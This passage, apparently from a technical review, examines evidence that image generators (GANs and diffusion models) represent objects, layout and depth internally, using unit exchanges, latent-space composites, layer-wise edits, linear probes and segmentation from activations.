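$$\text{IM}(U) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}_1,\mathbf{z}_2}\Big|\, f\big(\mathbf{r}_{U}(\mathbf{z}_2),\ \mathbf{r}_{\overline{U}}(\mathbf{z}_1)\big) - G(\mathbf{z}_1)\Big| .$$

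Averaging the three colours gives this influence map one number per pixel. The map uses absolute values because an exchange may brighten a pixel in one pair and darken it in the next. If the changes are +60 and −60, their mean is 0, but the mean of their absolute values is 60.

### Grouping units by where they act

A single unit usually has too small an effect to exchange anything a viewer would notice, so the units have to be grouped. Besserve and colleagues do this without a segmentation model. They compute an influence map for every unit, smooth it, and mark the quarter of the pixels where the influence is greatest. Each unit then becomes a row of zeros and ones in a matrix $S$, with one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this matrix as

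$$S \approx WH,$$

where the $K$ rows of $H$ are template regions and $W$ gives the amount of each template in each unit's map. A unit joins the group of the template with the largest weight. For example, if units A and B affect only pixels 1 and 2, and unit C affects only pixels 3 and 4, the templates $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ reproduce all three rows, and the groups are {A, B} and {C}. The researchers choose $K$, and they name the groups by looking at the templates.

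This procedure groups units by location in the frame. Besserve and colleagues prove that it recovers the true groups in a toy generator where each group has its own latent number and affects some part of the picture that no other group does. Their example is a background that always fills the borders and an object that always fills the centre. Closely cropped faces roughly fit this pattern, but pictures of churches don't, because trees may stand on the left in one and on the right in another. The influence map of a tree unit would therefore probably be spread over a wide area. Even for faces, we can't tell from the map alone whether a unit is for hair or for whatever is near the top of the picture.

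### Which combinations are possible

The same paper gives a precise meaning to the idea that a group of units is separate from the rest. Let $\mathcal{V}_U$ be the set of all values that the units in $U$ take as the latent vector varies, $\mathcal{V}_{\overline{U}}$ the corresponding set for the other units, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set for the whole layer. The group is modular if

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{V}_{U} \times \mathcal{V}_{\overline{U}},$$

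which means that every possible state of the group can occur together with every possible state of the rest. The set on the right is called a Cartesian product.

Suppose one group of units encodes whether a wall is stone or wooden, and the other units encode whether there is a tree. If the generator can produce all four combinations, the group is modular. If every wooden wall comes with a tree, only three occur. An exchange could then create a wooden wall without a tree, a combination that the later layers never received in training.

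Modularity depends on which combinations are possible, not on how common they are. The group would still be modular even if stone walls had trees beside them in 95 percent of pictures. Besserve and colleagues chose this definition because many earlier methods looked for statistically independent variables, but real properties, such as skin colour and hair colour, are often correlated.

An intervention is faithful if the original generator could have produced every resulting picture from some latent vector. Exchanging a modular group is always faithful, since the new combination was already possible. But a faithful intervention doesn't establish that the group is modular, because the later layers might turn an impossible combination into an ordinary picture of a church.

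Besserve and colleagues also show that exchanges are guaranteed to be faithful if the two groups of units depend on different latent numbers. Ordinary generators don't meet this condition, because the first layer mixes the whole latent vector into every unit. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether their groups are even approximately modular.

### Hair, koalas and teddy bears

The first experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In a variational autoencoder, a type of generator that learns by compressing and rebuilding photographs, three groups of units corresponded to background, face and hair. To check whether three groups was a sensible choice, the researchers clustered overlapping subsets of the influence maps and compared the results. More than 90 percent of the maps that subsets shared received the same label with three groups, and agreement dropped considerably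 with four. Exchanging the face group between two images gave one person the other's facial features but kept the original hair.

DCGAN, a simple GAN, gave less intuitive groups. One combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the picture, including both hair and background. The hybrids still looked good, so the groups evidently don't have to match the parts a person would name for the hybrids to be coherent.

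In BEGAN, a GAN that produced sharper faces, exchanging units had a visible effect only when it was done in two successive layers. Of the three groups of units, one transferred hair. The other two divided the face in a way that few people would: one transferred the mouth, nose and outline of the eyes, and the other the eyelids and face shape. Besserve and colleagues measured the FID between sets of 10,000 images, scaled so that the distance between real and generated faces was 1. The three sets of hybrids were only 0.036, 0.093 and 0.097 from the generator's ordinary output.

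These small distances suggest the exchanges are close to faithful. But exchanging hair leaves each hairstyle about as common as before, so only damaged pictures or unusual combinations can increase the distance, and a few bad hybrids among 10,000 would hardly affect it. An exchange that changed very little would also produce a small distance.

The experiments on BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet with class labels, come closest to recombining a scene. Some hybrids of a cock and an ostrich kept nearly the same bird but changed the background. Hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear included a teddy bear in a tree, but also a "teddy-koala" with the toy's texture and the animal's colour. Exchanging one group of units at an earlier block of layers produced a bird that mixed the shapes of the cock and the ostrich. The published hybrids are selected examples, so it is unclear how often an exchange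 separates object from background.

Training with labels that name only the main object also favored encoding object and background differently in BigGAN. Each block receives the label and the latent vector directly, so the blocks after the exchange presumably still receive the first picture's label and vector. These may account for some of what survives from that picture.

Besserve and colleagues gave three koala–teddy hybrids to four image classifiers. All four labelled one hybrid a koala, and they split evenly on the other two. The researchers describe the pictures as roughly teddy bears in koala surroundings and treat the koala labels as errors caused by the background. The labels could also be explained by the objects themselves being partly koala.

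### From crude collages to coherent scenes

Chai, Wulff and Isola (2021), in *Using Latent Space Regression to Analyze and Leverage Compositionality in GANs*, recombine parts in the picture instead of inside the network. They trained an encoder $E$, a network that estimates the latent vector behind a picture, and left the generator unchanged. The training pictures came from the generator, with random regions hidden by a mask $m$. If $\mathbf{x}_m$ is the masked picture, training minimises

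$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\Big[\lVert \mathbf{x} - G(E(\mathbf{x}_m, m))\rVert_2^2 + \mathcal{L}_p + \mathcal{L}_z\Big], \qquad \mathbf{x} = G(\mathbf{z}).$$

The first term compares pixels, $\mathcal{L}_p$ compares visual features, and $\mathcal{L}_z$ compares the estimated latent vector with the true one. For StyleGAN2, the encoder estimates a separate latent vector for each scale.

The test gives the encoder a collage of parts from different pictures, a kind of input it never received in training. For churches, a segmentation model cuts the sky from one random picture, a building from another, and trees and foreground from two more, then stacks them in that order. For living rooms, the parts include the floor and the coffee table. The pieces don't line up, and there are holes between them. The encoder receives the collage and a mask of the holes, but not the boundaries between pieces. It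 estimates one latent code, which the generator turns into a complete picture, called the composite.

Chai and colleagues measured realism with FID and density. Density counts the real photographs that have the generated picture among their near neighbours, so it is highest where real photographs are most crowded together. The figures below also include ordinary samples passed once through the encoder and generator, without collage.

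| | FID: samples | FID: collages | FID: composites | Density: samples | Density: re-encoded samples | Density: composites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, churches | 8.01 | 21.20 | 9.40 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Progressive GAN, living rooms | 13.17 | 72.82 | 14.90 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 10.43 | 81.82 | 17.41 | 1.27 | 1.55 | 1.69 |
| StyleGAN2, churches | 3.90 | 15.66 | 6.09 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.50 |
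| StyleGAN2, cars | 2.31 | 17.44 | 5.38 | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.51 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 2.86 | 92.15 | 24.09 | 1.17 | 1.61 | 2.01 |

Composites of scenes are nearly as realistic as the generators' ordinary pictures, as measured by FID. Poisson blending, a traditional way of hiding seams, gave the living-room collages an FID of 47.84, so smoothing the edges is not enough to make a collage realistic. To measure how well the parts survive, the researchers averaged the absolute pixel difference between collage and composite outside the holes. This error was between 0.24 and 0.30 for all six generators. It was 0.26 for the church Progressive GAN, compared with 0.194 when the encoder rebuilt masked inputs in a separate test of its training. Much of the error therefore probably comes from the encoder's ordinary inaccuracy and not from mixing parts.

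Chai and colleagues conclude that the latent vector is already compositional, so there is no need to look in the middle layers. Their test shows that, for many combinations of parts, some latent vector produces something similar and a trained network can find it. But the test doesn't identify any numbers in the latent vector that encode the tree.

### Separate parts or a pull towards typical pictures

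A generator with separate variables for sky, building and trees should be able to turn such collages into coherent scenes, but so should an encoder and generator that map any input to the nearest ordinary church. In one example, the input shows a blue car on top of a yellow car that is still partly visible. The output contains a single consistent car, which is a sensible repair but discards part of the input.

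The density figures are evidence of such a pull. In all six cases, density is highest for composites, lower for re-encoded samples and lowest for the generator's own samples. Composites are therefore more typical than the generator's usual output, and the encoder causes some of this even without a collage. The pull isn't towards a few average pictures, at least for scenes. Coverage, the share of real photographs with at least one generated picture nearby, is 0.78 for both samples and composites of Progressive GAN churches. For StyleGAN2 faces, it falls from 0.90 for samples to 0.74 for composites.

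A comparison on 200 collages of real church photographs helps to separate the encoder's contribution from the generator's:

| | Pixel error | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Filling only the holes | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Redrawing from a map of object classes | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Progressive GAN, direct search | 0.23 | 1.04 |
| Progressive GAN, encoder | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| StyleGAN2, direct search | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| StyleGAN2, encoder | 0.36 | 1.86 |

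Direct search adjusts the latent code until the picture matches the collage, without an encoder. For StyleGAN2, it preserves the parts much better than the encoder does but gives less realistic pictures. In one published example, direct search leaves a tower floating in the air, while the encoder versions complete its base. Much of StyleGAN2's coherence in this test therefore comes from the encoder. For the Progressive GAN, direct search gives better preservation and more realistic pictures, so the generator seems to provide most of the coherence.

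The second row roughly shows what happens when a method keeps only the class and outline of each part. Its error is 0.50, compared with 0.32 and 0.36 for the encoders, so the composites probably also preserve some of each part's appearance. But pixel error is a crude measure of this, because a composite with a different tree of the same colour would have a lower error than one with the right tree slightly out of place.

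Chai and colleagues also compared composites with latent blends. A latent blend of $\mathbf{x}_1$, the picture to keep, and $\mathbf{x}_2$, the source of a new part, is $G(\alpha E(\mathbf{x}_1) + (1-\alpha)E(\mathbf{x}_2))$, where $1-\alpha$ is usually proportional to the area of the new part. Over 500 samples, composites were closer than blends to both the region meant to stay and the part meant to change. A pull towards typical pictures can't explain this difference by itself, because it affects the blends too. However, this is an easy test for composites, because a blend has no information about which region should change.

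Leakage is more directly relevant. For 100 faces, the researchers replaced one part, such as the mouth, with the same part from 20 other faces and measured how much the rest of the picture varied. If $v_c$ is the normalised standard deviation at each pixel and $m_c$ marks the replaced part, the leakage is

$$s_c = \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - m_c) \odot v_c\big].$$

If the generator represents parts separately, this should be near zero. In StyleGAN2 it was 0.045 for the mouth, 0.140 for hair and 0.248 for skin. The average over all parts was 0.105, compared with 0.093 for the older Progressive GAN, so the more realistic generator didn't separate the parts better overall. Small parts also tend to score lower because replacing a mouth changes much less of the encoder's input than replacing the skin.

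There are no such figures for scenes, but there are published maps for cars. In these, changing the colour of a rear door changed the whole body, while changing a tyre had a very local effect. This suggests that the body varies as a unit, and that the generator does more than match a patch to its immediate neighbours. Some leakage is desirable, as when a window pasted into a living room produced a reflection on the floor.

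A test with unusual combinations would distinguish the explanations better. If parts have separate variables, the generator should preserve a snowy tree and a sunlit desert church in a collage about as well as parts that often occur together. If the results come mostly from the generator's tendency to produce typical pictures, the error should rise as the combination becomes rarer.

### Changing the code at one layer

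Exchanges and collages divide a picture into regions. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, divide it by kind of property instead. They used StyleGAN, which computes an intermediate latent vector $\mathbf{w}$ and feeds it to every layer instead of only the first. Layer $\ell$ receives its own version,

$$\mathbf{y}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{A}^{(\ell)}\mathbf{w} + \mathbf{b}^{(\ell)},$$

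where $\mathbf{A}^{(\ell)}$ and $\mathbf{b}^{(\ell)}$ are learned. An experimenter can therefore change the code at one layer and leave the others as they were.

To find a direction for a property such as indoor lighting, Yang and colleagues generated 500,000 images and scored them with a classifier trained on labelled photographs. They took the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring images and fitted a flat boundary between the latent codes of the two groups. The direction $\mathbf{n}_i$ is perpendicular to that boundary. They scored room type and layout with other classifiers, and colour with a histogram of hues. They defined layout by the position of the line where two walls meet.

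A boundary alone is weak evidence that the generator can vary a property. In a bedroom generator, the least accurate boundary was the one for "railroad", and even that one separated its two groups with 72.3 percent accuracy. The researchers therefore moved 1,000 new latent codes along each direction and measured how much the classifier's score $F_i$ rose:

$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\Big(F_i\big(G(\mathbf{z}^k + \lambda\mathbf{n}_i)\big) - F_i\big(G(\mathbf{z}^k)\big),\ 0\Big),$$

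with $K = 1000$ and $\lambda = 2$. For the analysis by layer, they changed $\mathbf{y}^{(\ell)}$ in place of $\mathbf{z}$. This check removed properties that are true of nearly every bedroom, such as "enclosed area", and kept ones that vary, such as "wood".

Because the formula ignores decreases, $\Delta s_i$ is positive even for a change that has no consistent effect. If a score rises by 0.2 in half the images and falls by 0.2 in the other half, $\Delta s_i$ is 0.1 although the mean change is zero. The measure is therefore better for ranking properties than for showing that any one of them is controlled. Random directions would be a useful baseline.

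The main analysis used a generator trained on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms together. It has 14 layers, which Yang and colleagues divided into four groups based on the scores. They then moved the codes of 500 images at different layers and asked 20 people per property which layers gave the most appropriate change:

| | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 6–11 | Layers 12–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
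| Layout | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Attributes, such as lighting | 0% | 5% | 85% | 5% |
| Colour scheme | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

"Objects" here means the set of objects typical of a type of room. Moving a generated living room towards a bedroom turned sofas into beds and pillows, and moving on towards a dining room turned beds into tables and chairs. Ceilings and floors mostly stayed the same, and a lamp at the edge of one picture remained after the change to a bedroom. So the generator can change which object is in a given place while keeping the room's layout. The experiment doesn't show that the generator has a separate variable for the sofa, since a single direction changed all the typical furniture at once. The units that match individual objects in the middle layers of a Progressive GAN are better evidence that objects are represented separately.

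Two further edits support the division between layers. Increasing the indoor lighting at all layers also changed the furniture, but increasing it only at layers 6–11 did not. At layers 0–1, the directions for layout, objects, lighting and colour all changed the viewpoint and little else. The kind of change therefore depended more on the layer than on the direction. Attributes within the same level were less well separated, and increasing the indoor lighting also changed the natural lighting.

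The architecture probably explains some of this. StyleGAN uses two layers at each grid size, so layers 0 and 1 work on a 4×4 grid and layers 12 and 13 on the full 256×256 pixels. A 4×4 grid is too coarse for the pattern of a carpet, and the last two layers can do little to move a wall. But the architecture doesn't require a change of room type to keep the layout and replace the furniture.

Of the three studies, Yang and colleagues' depends most on labels, because they can find only directions for which a classifier exists, and the same classifiers help to verify the result. Chai and colleagues needed a segmentation model mainly to produce thousands of collages automatically, and regions that people selected by hand also gave coherent composites. Besserve and colleagues found their groups without labels, so the groups may not correspond to objects, as the DCGAN faces show.

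### Layer roles in diffusion models

Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, reports a similar exchange for diffusion models. The model generates two images in parallel, and at every denoising step one layer's activations pass from one image into the other. In almost all the models, some layers mainly affected structure, others content, and others surface detail and colour. No single layer determined the whole picture in the way that a GAN's latent vector does.

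In most models the content layers came before the surface layers, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 they came after, and in Kandinsky all the important layers were in the second half of the network. The division between content and surface layers also appeared in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, transformers that keep the same grid of patches throughout. Changes in grid size therefore can't be the only reason layers specialise, though they may explain much of the neat order in StyleGAN.

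Some properties have no layer of their own. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines pictures of written signs.

In Stable Diffusion 3, one layer controls the wording of a sign but not the style of the lettering, which *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* traces to at least seven layers.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They used it to estimate how much each component of the generator contributes to an attribute described in words. Intervening on the highest-ranked components changed that attribute in the generated images. The ranking differed substantially between attributes, so a few broad roles such as structure, content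 and surface are at best a coarse summary of what the components do.

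## Moving the foreground object in Stable Diffusion

Swapping a layer between two pictures in a diffusion model affects the whole frame, so it can't show whether the model has a variable for one object's position. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested this more directly by making Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a picture's main object in a different place without changing the prompt or the starting noise. To do this, they first had to find out how the model's activations encode the object's position.

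### Reading foreground and depth from activations

Chen and colleagues used probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from another network's activations. At each position of a layer's grid, the foreground probe computes two weighted sums of the activations, one for "foreground" and one for "background", using the same weights at every position. It picks the label with the larger sum. The depth probe computes a single weighted sum. Both probes then enlarge their coarse maps to the picture's 512×512 pixels. Probes this simple can do little computation of their own, so if they predict a property accurately, the layer must already contain it in an accessible form.

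The researchers generated 1,000 images, each from a different prompt and in 15 denoising steps. They discarded images that were offensive, visibly corrupted, without depth (such as black-and-white comic art) or without a clear foreground object. They trained the probes on 246 of the remaining 617 images and tested them on the other 371. TRACER, a network that marks the objects most likely to attract a viewer's attention, produced the foreground labels. MiDaS, a network that estimates relative depth from a single image, produced the depth labels. The probes therefore learned to use activations during generation to predict the two networks' outputs for the finished image.

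The score for the foreground is the Dice overlap. For two regions $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which is 0 for regions that don't touch and 1 for identical ones. Dice is more generous than IoU. If the regions cover 300 and 400 pixels and share 200, the IoU is 0.4 but the Dice overlap is 400/700, or 0.57. For depth, the score is the root mean squared error, which has no physical unit here because MiDaS gives only relative depth.

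| | Foreground: Dice (higher is better) | Depth: error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Image decoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image decoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoiser, step 15 | at most 0.30 | at least 0.95 |

The untrained network is a necessary control because a layer has up to 1,280 numbers per position, so a probe might find a combination that fits by accident. Probes scored low on the untrained network, which makes that unlikely. A fixed mask in the middle of the picture would have been another useful baseline, since main objects tend to be there.

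The denoiser's foreground score at step 15 is less remarkable than it looks, because the picture is finished by then and a probe on the image decoder, which turns the compressed image into pixels, already reaches 0.71. But the decoder probe's depth error stays high even for the finished picture, so the denoiser must have computed something about depth that isn't available in the same simple form in the decoder.

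All these scores come from probes on self-attention layers, in which each position can use information from every other position. Probes on convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring positions, did worse. They began to improve only where the grid had shrunk to 8×8 positions, so that a few neighbouring positions covered much of the picture. This makes sense if telling the foreground from the background requires information from the whole scene.

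### Foreground in a noisy picture

At step 5, the partly denoised picture still looks like noise to a person. TRACER couldn't find the main object in pictures at this stage, but in a published example the probe outlined it by step 2. In another example, the probe's depth map showed the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while MiDaS couldn't show it until step 11. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents the scene's layout well before a viewer can see it.

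This comparison probably exaggerates the lead. The image decoder received the noisy version of the picture, whereas the model's own early estimates of the finished picture tend to be blurred rather than noisy, so a viewer or TRACER might find the object in them much sooner. A fairer comparison would train the same probe on those estimates, as *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* recommends. The result at step 5 still shows that the model settles the object's position early, but it doesn't show that this happens long before the position can be detected in the model's output.

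### Writing a shifted mask into the activations

To intervene, Chen and colleagues took the foreground mask of a finished picture and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They then generated the picture again from the same prompt and noise, stopping at a chosen layer. They altered that layer's activations until the probe's output matched the shifted mask, then let generation continue.

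The gradient of the probe's error determines how to alter the activations. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the activations at one position and $\mathbf{w}$ the probe's foreground weights minus its background weights. Let $y$ be 1 if the position lies inside the shifted mask and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside the enlargement to full size, the probe's probability of foreground and the gradient of its error are

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{r}} = (p - y)\,\mathbf{w}.$$

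In an invented example, a position has activations $\mathbf{r} = (0, 1)$ and the probe has weights $\mathbf{w} = (2, -1)$, so the probability of foreground is 0.27. If the shifted mask covers this position, the gradient is $-0.73\,\mathbf{w}$, and one full step against it changes the activations to $(1.46, 0.27)$, which raises the probability to 0.93. At the object's old position, where $p$ is high and $y$ is 0, the same rule subtracts a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$. The activations change little where the probe already agrees with the shifted mask.

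The procedure therefore resembles inserting a foreground signal at the new place and removing it from the old one. Unlike the door units of the Progressive GAN, this signal combines all the numbers at a position. The changes don't lie exactly along $\mathbf{w}$, because the researchers used Adam, an optimisation method that rescales the step for each number separately.

For the foreground, they altered the nine self-attention layers in the second half of the denoiser during the first five steps. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map and altered all 16 self-attention layers during the first three steps. They made five shifts for each of the 371 test images, or about 1,855 interventions of each kind. They then measured the new pictures with TRACER and MiDaS.

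| | After the intervention | Original picture |
|---|---|---|
| Median Dice overlap with the shifted mask | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Median error against the shifted depth map | 0.63 | 1.02 |

The original picture scores as high as 0.46 because a large object still overlaps its own shifted outline. For example, if a square object 300 pixels wide is meant to move 100 pixels right and 100 down, its original and target outlines share 200×200 pixels, so the overlap before any change is 40,000/90,000, or 0.44. If the model moves the object only half as far, the overlap rises to 0.69. If the object doesn't move but grows into a 400-pixel square that covers both places, the overlap is 0.72. We can't tell from the median alone whether objects typically moved the full distance with altered outlines, moved part of the way, or expanded.

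The published pictures show objects that moved, including a motorbike that crosses the frame in a series of images generated from the same prompt and noise. Measuring the distance between the centres of the old and new masks would show how typical these examples are.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues copied an object's depth values to another place in the depth map. The model drew an additional object there, and when they increased the copy's depth, the new object appeared farther away. They had to edit each depth map by hand, so there are only a few examples. These examples still show more than shifting an object does, because the picture gains an object at a place and distance the researchers chose.

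### Why only the early steps matter

Altering the activations at five steps was enough to move the foreground object, and three steps were enough to change depth. Altering more steps added almost nothing, and late interventions couldn't effectively move the object. Yet the probes were slightly more accurate at the end than at step 5. Late in generation, the probes can therefore easily read the object's position from the activations, but that information no longer controls where the object appears.

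This is probably because the denoiser recomputes its activations at each step from the partly denoised picture. By the late steps, that picture already shows the object in its old place, which conflicts with the altered activations. A high probe score at a step therefore doesn't mean that intervening there will work, even in a model where intervening at other steps does.

### Which explanations the intervention rules out

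Chen and colleagues compare the altered pictures only with the originals, not with pictures that received an equally large random change. A purely random change should not push the object towards the chosen place, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the higher overlap. But the gradient at each position is a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$, so the intervention marks out the new place whatever $\mathbf{w}$ is. Any strong difference between the activations inside the mask and those around it might be enough to move the object there. Writing the same mask along a random direction, with changes of the same size, would test whether the probe's direction matters.

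Gradients can also produce changes that alter a probe's answer but have little effect on anything the generator uses. The researchers were not misled by such changes, because they measured the finished picture with TRACER instead of relying on the probe's answer. These changes could explain why some objects barely moved, but not why others did. The altered activations may still lie outside the model's usual range, and a direction that steers the output need not be one that the model normally uses.

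It is less certain that the intervention left everything else unchanged than that it moved the object. The two scores measure only the foreground outline and the depth map, so a picture could score well even if the dog had changed breed or the garden behind it had become a street. Comparing the object's appearance before and after the move, as well as the background outside both masks, would show how much else changed.

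The variable is also much coarser than the tree and door units of the GANs. "Foreground" can be a person, a chair or a machine, and the background combines trees, sky and buildings. A model could have this one distinction and no separate variables for different objects. The foreground direction may also partly encode focus, since some of the generated pictures have a sharp subject against a blurred background. Testing the intervention only on pictures that are sharp throughout would help separate foreground from focus. Finding finer variables requires other methods, such as sparse autoencoders.

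### Object structure from captions

Stable Diffusion learned from pictures with captions, so it may have learned partly from the words how to divide a scene into objects. Chen and colleagues describe the model as trained solely on two-dimensional images, which is correct in that it had no depth data but omits the text. The text could matter because, according to *Open-Vocabulary Panoptic Segmentation with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), feeding it in through cross-attention encourages the denoiser's visual features to correlate with the descriptions.

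A caption such as "a dog on a beach" names two things but gives no outline or distance. Captions are therefore a better explanation for how a model distinguishes dogs from beaches than for how it forms an accurate mask or depth map. They could still help with outlines indirectly, because if the activations in one region respond to "dog" and those next to it respond to "beach", the border between them is also the dog's outline.

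Leaving the prompt empty doesn't remove this influence, because the weights that produce the activations come from training with captions. *Studying Image Diffusion Features for Zero-Shot Video Object Segmentation* (Delatolas, Kalogeiton and Papadopoulos, 2025) used diffusion activations to follow objects through videos. Given an object's mask in the first frame, the method matches positions in later frames to earlier ones and copies the mask across. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, it scored 69.8 out of 100 with an empty prompt and 70.2 with the correct text, where the score averages region and contour accuracy. The prompt therefore made little difference for this task.

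### Objects in generators trained without text

The more relevant evidence comes from models that never received captions. In *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) studied diffusion models trained on bedrooms, cats and horses from LSUN and on a collection of faces. They added noise to a real photograph, ran the denoiser on it, and collected activations from five of the denoiser's blocks at three late steps, which gave 8,448 numbers for each pixel. They then trained ten small classifiers to predict each pixel's class from these numbers, and assigned the class by majority vote.

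The classifiers needed very few labelled photographs. With 40 bedrooms, they reached a mean IoU of 49.4 percent across 28 classes, including pillows, lamp shades and curtain rods. With 30 horses, they reached 65.0 percent across 21 classes. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of photographs, reached 45.0 and 63.4 percent after training on the same collections. Learning to reconstruct pictures, with or without diffusion, thus seems to make many object classes decodable.

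These classifiers are weaker evidence than linear probes about how the model itself represents a scene. They have hidden layers and can combine activations in complicated ways, so some of the division into objects could arise in the classifier. Baranchuk and colleagues also grouped the activations into five clusters without using any labels. In the published examples, clusters from the middle blocks covered coherent objects and parts, which makes it more likely that the division already exists in the activations.

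Early steps were uninformative in this study, whereas Chen and colleagues could read the foreground by step 5. The two results are compatible, because a heavily noised real photograph is consistent with many different pictures, and the activations can't show which one is correct. When the model generates its own picture, the correct mask is the one that matches whatever it goes on to draw, and the prompt gives further information. A main object is also larger than a curtain rod, and Baranchuk and colleagues found that classes of large objects become readable earlier than classes of small ones.

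More recent comparisons also suggest that captions aren't needed to decode objects. In the video test, Delatolas and colleagues scored 76.1 with ADM, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and 69.8 with the larger Stable Diffusion 2.1. Even if ADM's training included ImageNet's class labels, these don't outline objects. But the test supplies the object's mask in the first frame, so the activations only have to match patches between frames, which a model could do well without grouping the patches into objects. *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion* (2023) had already found that such matching emerges without explicit supervision.

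In *gen2seg*, Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash (2025) tested whether a model can group pixels into objects. They started with a masked autoencoder trained only on unlabelled ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it to paint each object in a different colour. The fine-tuning images were synthetic, with masks only for indoor furnishings and cars. They then tested the model on types of object that had no masks in the fine-tuning data, such as people and animals, using a single point at an object's centre to specify which one to outline.

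| Mean IoU (percent) on new object types | Large objects | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, large version | 50.0 | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| Masked autoencoder, base version | 44.6 | 17.8 | 2.9 |
| DINO, base version | 35.0 | 11.0 | 1.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 57.6 | 38.8 | 8.5 |
| SAM, trained on over a billion masks | 57.0 | 59.5 | 56.9 |

For large objects, a model trained without captions came fairly close to both Stable Diffusion and SAM, a specialist segmentation model. Fine-tuning on masks of only five types of furnishings still gave 42.1 percent. This is strong evidence that a network can learn a general way of grouping pixels into objects from pictures alone. Captions may still help. Stable Diffusion did better on objects of every size, but it also learned from far more pictures and worked at a higher resolution.

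Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash attribute the lead over DINO to generative training. That comparison is less controlled, because they had to connect DINO to another model's image decoder, while the masked autoencoder kept the decoder it was trained with. A masked autoencoder is also only loosely a generator, since it completes photographs instead of producing them from noise. Fine-tuning adjusted the whole network, so the masks show what the original training made easy to learn, not which variables the network used before fine-tuning.

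### Segmentation with current image generators

*Diffuse2Seg* (Hümmer, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) extracts much more detailed scene divisions than one foreground mask. The method runs a single denoising step of an unchanged Stable Diffusion 2 on each photograph, with an empty prompt, and records how strongly each position attends to every other position in two self-attention layers. It then spreads a signal from each point on a regular grid to the positions most strongly linked to that point, slowing the spread at edges. Merging the resulting regions at several levels gives masks for whole objects, their parts, and areas such as road and sky.

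Without training on masks, the method found 4.3 to 7.1 percentage points more of the labelled regions than UnSAM, the best earlier unsupervised method, across five types of image. This answers part of the worry about coarseness, because the activations evidently contain more than a division into foreground and background. However, the regions have no class names, the spreading procedure does some of the grouping, and the model had also trained on captions.

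Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, trained Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, to answer vision tasks with pictures. They continued its training on its original data plus a small share of vision tasks. A typical instruction is to colour every skateboard yellow, and a program converts the coloured picture into a mask. The resulting model, Vision Banana, reached a mean IoU of 69.9 percent on street scenes with 19 classes, compared with 65.2 percent for SAM 3. Across four datasets, an average of 92.9 percent of its depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, compared with 91.8 percent for Depth Anything 3.

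Gabeur and colleagues see strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary internal representations, because the extra training was light and the model remained about as good at generating images. That is plausible, but the tuning data included masks from other models and exact depths from synthetic scenes, and the base model takes text prompts. We therefore can't tell from this result what the generator learned from pictures and what it learned from words. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) examines how well generators handle depth, segmentation and counting without tuning.

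All of this segmentation work gives only correlational evidence about how a generator draws. It shows that one can obtain object regions from activations, or from a network after further training, but none of these studies changes a region inside the generator to see whether the drawn object changes to match. For diffusion models, the causal evidence here comes from a model trained with captions, and the evidence without captions comes only from decoding. The Progressive GANs also had no captions, so the interventions on their tree and door units remain better evidence that object variables can control a picture without help from text.

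Baranchuk and colleagues' bedroom model would be well suited to combining the two approaches. An experimenter could train linear probes for pillows and lamps on bedrooms that the model generates, because noisy photographs are uninformative at the early steps, when it should still be possible to move an object. The experimenter could then shift the mask of one pillow. If that pillow moved while the bed and the other pillows stayed in place, this would suggest that a diffusion model without captions has a separate variable for it.

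## Finding and editing object features in newer diffusion models

Chen and colleagues used a single foreground direction to move objects as different as a dog and a motorbike. Sparse autoencoders can find many candidate directions for particular kinds of object without using labels.

### Why single units mix concepts

A layer with 1,280 units can have at most 1,280 fully separate directions, but pictures contain far more kinds of thing than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra concepts with directions that overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts occur at any one place. Each unit then contributes to many directions, so its feature map may match several unrelated things.

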